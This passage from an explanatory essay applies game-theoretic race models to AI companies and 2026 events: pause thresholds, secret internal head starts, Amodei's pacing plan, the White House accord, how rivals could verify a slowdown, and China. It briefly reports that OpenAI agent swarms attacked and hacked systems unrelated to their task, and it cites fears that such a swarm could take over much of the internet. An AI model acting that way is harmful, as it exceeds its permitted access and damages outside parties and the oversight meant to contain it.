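These thresholds are low because racing in this example is so dangerous that almost any chance of stopping is worth taking. With the milder danger, a company needs to be about 50 percent sure it can trust its rival, even if news takes only six months to arrive. If the companies are less sure than that, both race until disaster strikes. People who disagree about the danger will therefore also disagree about how much trust an agreement needs.

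Better monitoring can even make an agreement harder to reach. If both companies are supposed to stop on the same day, each may be tempted to wait and check that the other has stopped, and a company loses less by waiting when news arrives faster. In the original example, if a company thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, a joint stop can work when the news takes longer than about 28 months to arrive on average. It fails at shorter delays, until the delay falls below about seven months and stopping becomes possible again. A small improvement in monitoring might therefore do harm, even though a large one would help.

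In the model, stopping is permanent, but a real company could restart whenever it liked. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the threat of restarting could help companies stop earlier, but it could also support a longer race.

### Hidden capabilities

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September, Fudenberg and Koh analyze a race in which companies can speed up, slow down and resume. They assume that safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the companies' top speed, and that disaster is possible only while the leading model is ahead of it. Under these assumptions, companies can keep improving their models without risk as long as none of them gets ahead of safety research.

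Whether rivals can keep to a common safe pace depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a company moving at top speed raises its own profits at a rate of 30 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25 percent, while safety research moves at half that top speed. Suppose also that racing ahead of safety brings a constant yearly rate of disaster. If that rate is below 2.5 percent, the companies can't sustain a common safe pace. Between 2.5 and 15 percent, they may settle into either a safe pace or a race. Above 15 percent, a leader does better by slowing down, so both companies racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium. Companies can therefore find it easier to agree to slow down when the technology is more dangerous, as long as they recognize the danger.

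Secrecy makes agreement harder. Companies often use a model internally before they release it, so one could break an agreement and build up a lead before its rival noticed. If profits and risks begin only at release, and companies discount the future at 10 percent a year, the formulas give these limits for the example:

| Yearly rate of disaster when racing | Longest secret head start at which a safe pace can hold |
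|---|---|
| 3 percent | 6 months |
| 5 percent | 2.6 years |
| 10 percent | 9 years |

The first row is the worrying one because six months is only twice the three months of internal use in the earlier example of an unreleased AI system. The problem may also be worse than in the model, because internal systems can be dangerous before release and can help build their successors.

### What the companies did in 2026

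At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Their answers are consistent with a coordination game, though an executive who secretly hoped to carry on while the others paused might say the same in public.

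In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. In the worked example, pausing while a rival races is the better choice only if catastrophe is extremely bad compared with losing, so the decision is easy to understand. But that isn't a reason to give up on pausing altogether. Anthropic could have promised to pause if its rivals did, and it would have lost little if they refused.

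*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to coordinate a slowdown.

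Amodei agreed in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

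His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Unlike a pause, this step does a company little harm if its rivals don't follow, and it makes later promises easier to check. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that Altman promised to do the same, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path but that details still had to be worked out.

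The second step is harder because antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would need the government's help. Critics object that such help could mainly protect the leading companies. This is a real danger if the rules lock in each company's position or are too expensive for newcomers to follow. Musk's support doesn't settle the question, because a company that is behind may welcome a slowdown that gives it time to catch up.

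On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

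Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps*, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

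The same day, according to Basu, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report gave rivals a reason to doubt one another. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released record-setting models eight days apart. Neither broke an agreement, since nobody had agreed on a pace, but there was little sign that two months of support for slowing down had changed how the companies competed.

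### What rivals would have to see

Release dates are a poor guide to how fast a company is working. To hold each other to a slowdown, companies would need to know how capable their rivals' unreleased models are and how much computing power goes into improving them. They would also need to know how much of the research AI systems are doing by themselves, because a company could speed up without using more computing power.

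Outside evaluators could provide much of this, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest using them to shorten the secret head start. Evaluators help only if their findings reach rivals or a regulator the rivals trust. The accord's auditors report to a committee of each company's own board. That may catch careless engineers, but OpenAI wouldn't learn from it whether Anthropic has slowed down. Evaluators could report whether a company was within an agreed limit without revealing how its models work, which would also give competitors less to copy.

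Someone also has to respond when cheating is detected. A rival can speed up again, but that only restarts the race. A government could discourage cheating by fining the cheater or restricting its computing power, but the companies have no such power over one another.

### Doubts about China

Evaluators inside American companies can't show what Chinese companies are doing. Opponents of a moratorium therefore warn that it would give China the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, raised this objection in 2025 and pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence.

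The objection is strong against a long pause by the United States alone but weaker against a short slowdown, because American companies lead by about seven months and could give up part of that lead. Suppose they worked at half speed for a year. If Chinese companies still made a full year's progress, the gap would shrink from seven months to one. But followers learn a great deal from the leaders' models and discoveries, so some of their progress would slow too. If half of China's progress depended on the American frontier, the gap would still be about four months.

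Nobody knows the true share, and slower American progress might encourage China to do more research of its own. American companies would also have to protect their models well enough that theft couldn't wipe out their lead while they slowed down.

Amodei shares some of the concern about China. In January he argued that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*. He supports restricting chip exports to China, and his September plan calls for agreements with authoritarian governments only as far as possible, with serious attention to checking compliance. Export controls give the United States time to slow down, but they may make Chinese leaders less willing to let American inspectors in.

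A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on research, at least until better software let a country do much more with fewer chips. Under an agreement with China, the United States could also slow down for a fixed period at first and extend the slowdown only if inspectors found that China had slowed down too. The United States would then risk a few months of its lead instead of all of it. Trump would have to offer the deal, though he has said he doesn't want to govern the technology jointly with Xi, and China would have to accept the inspectors.
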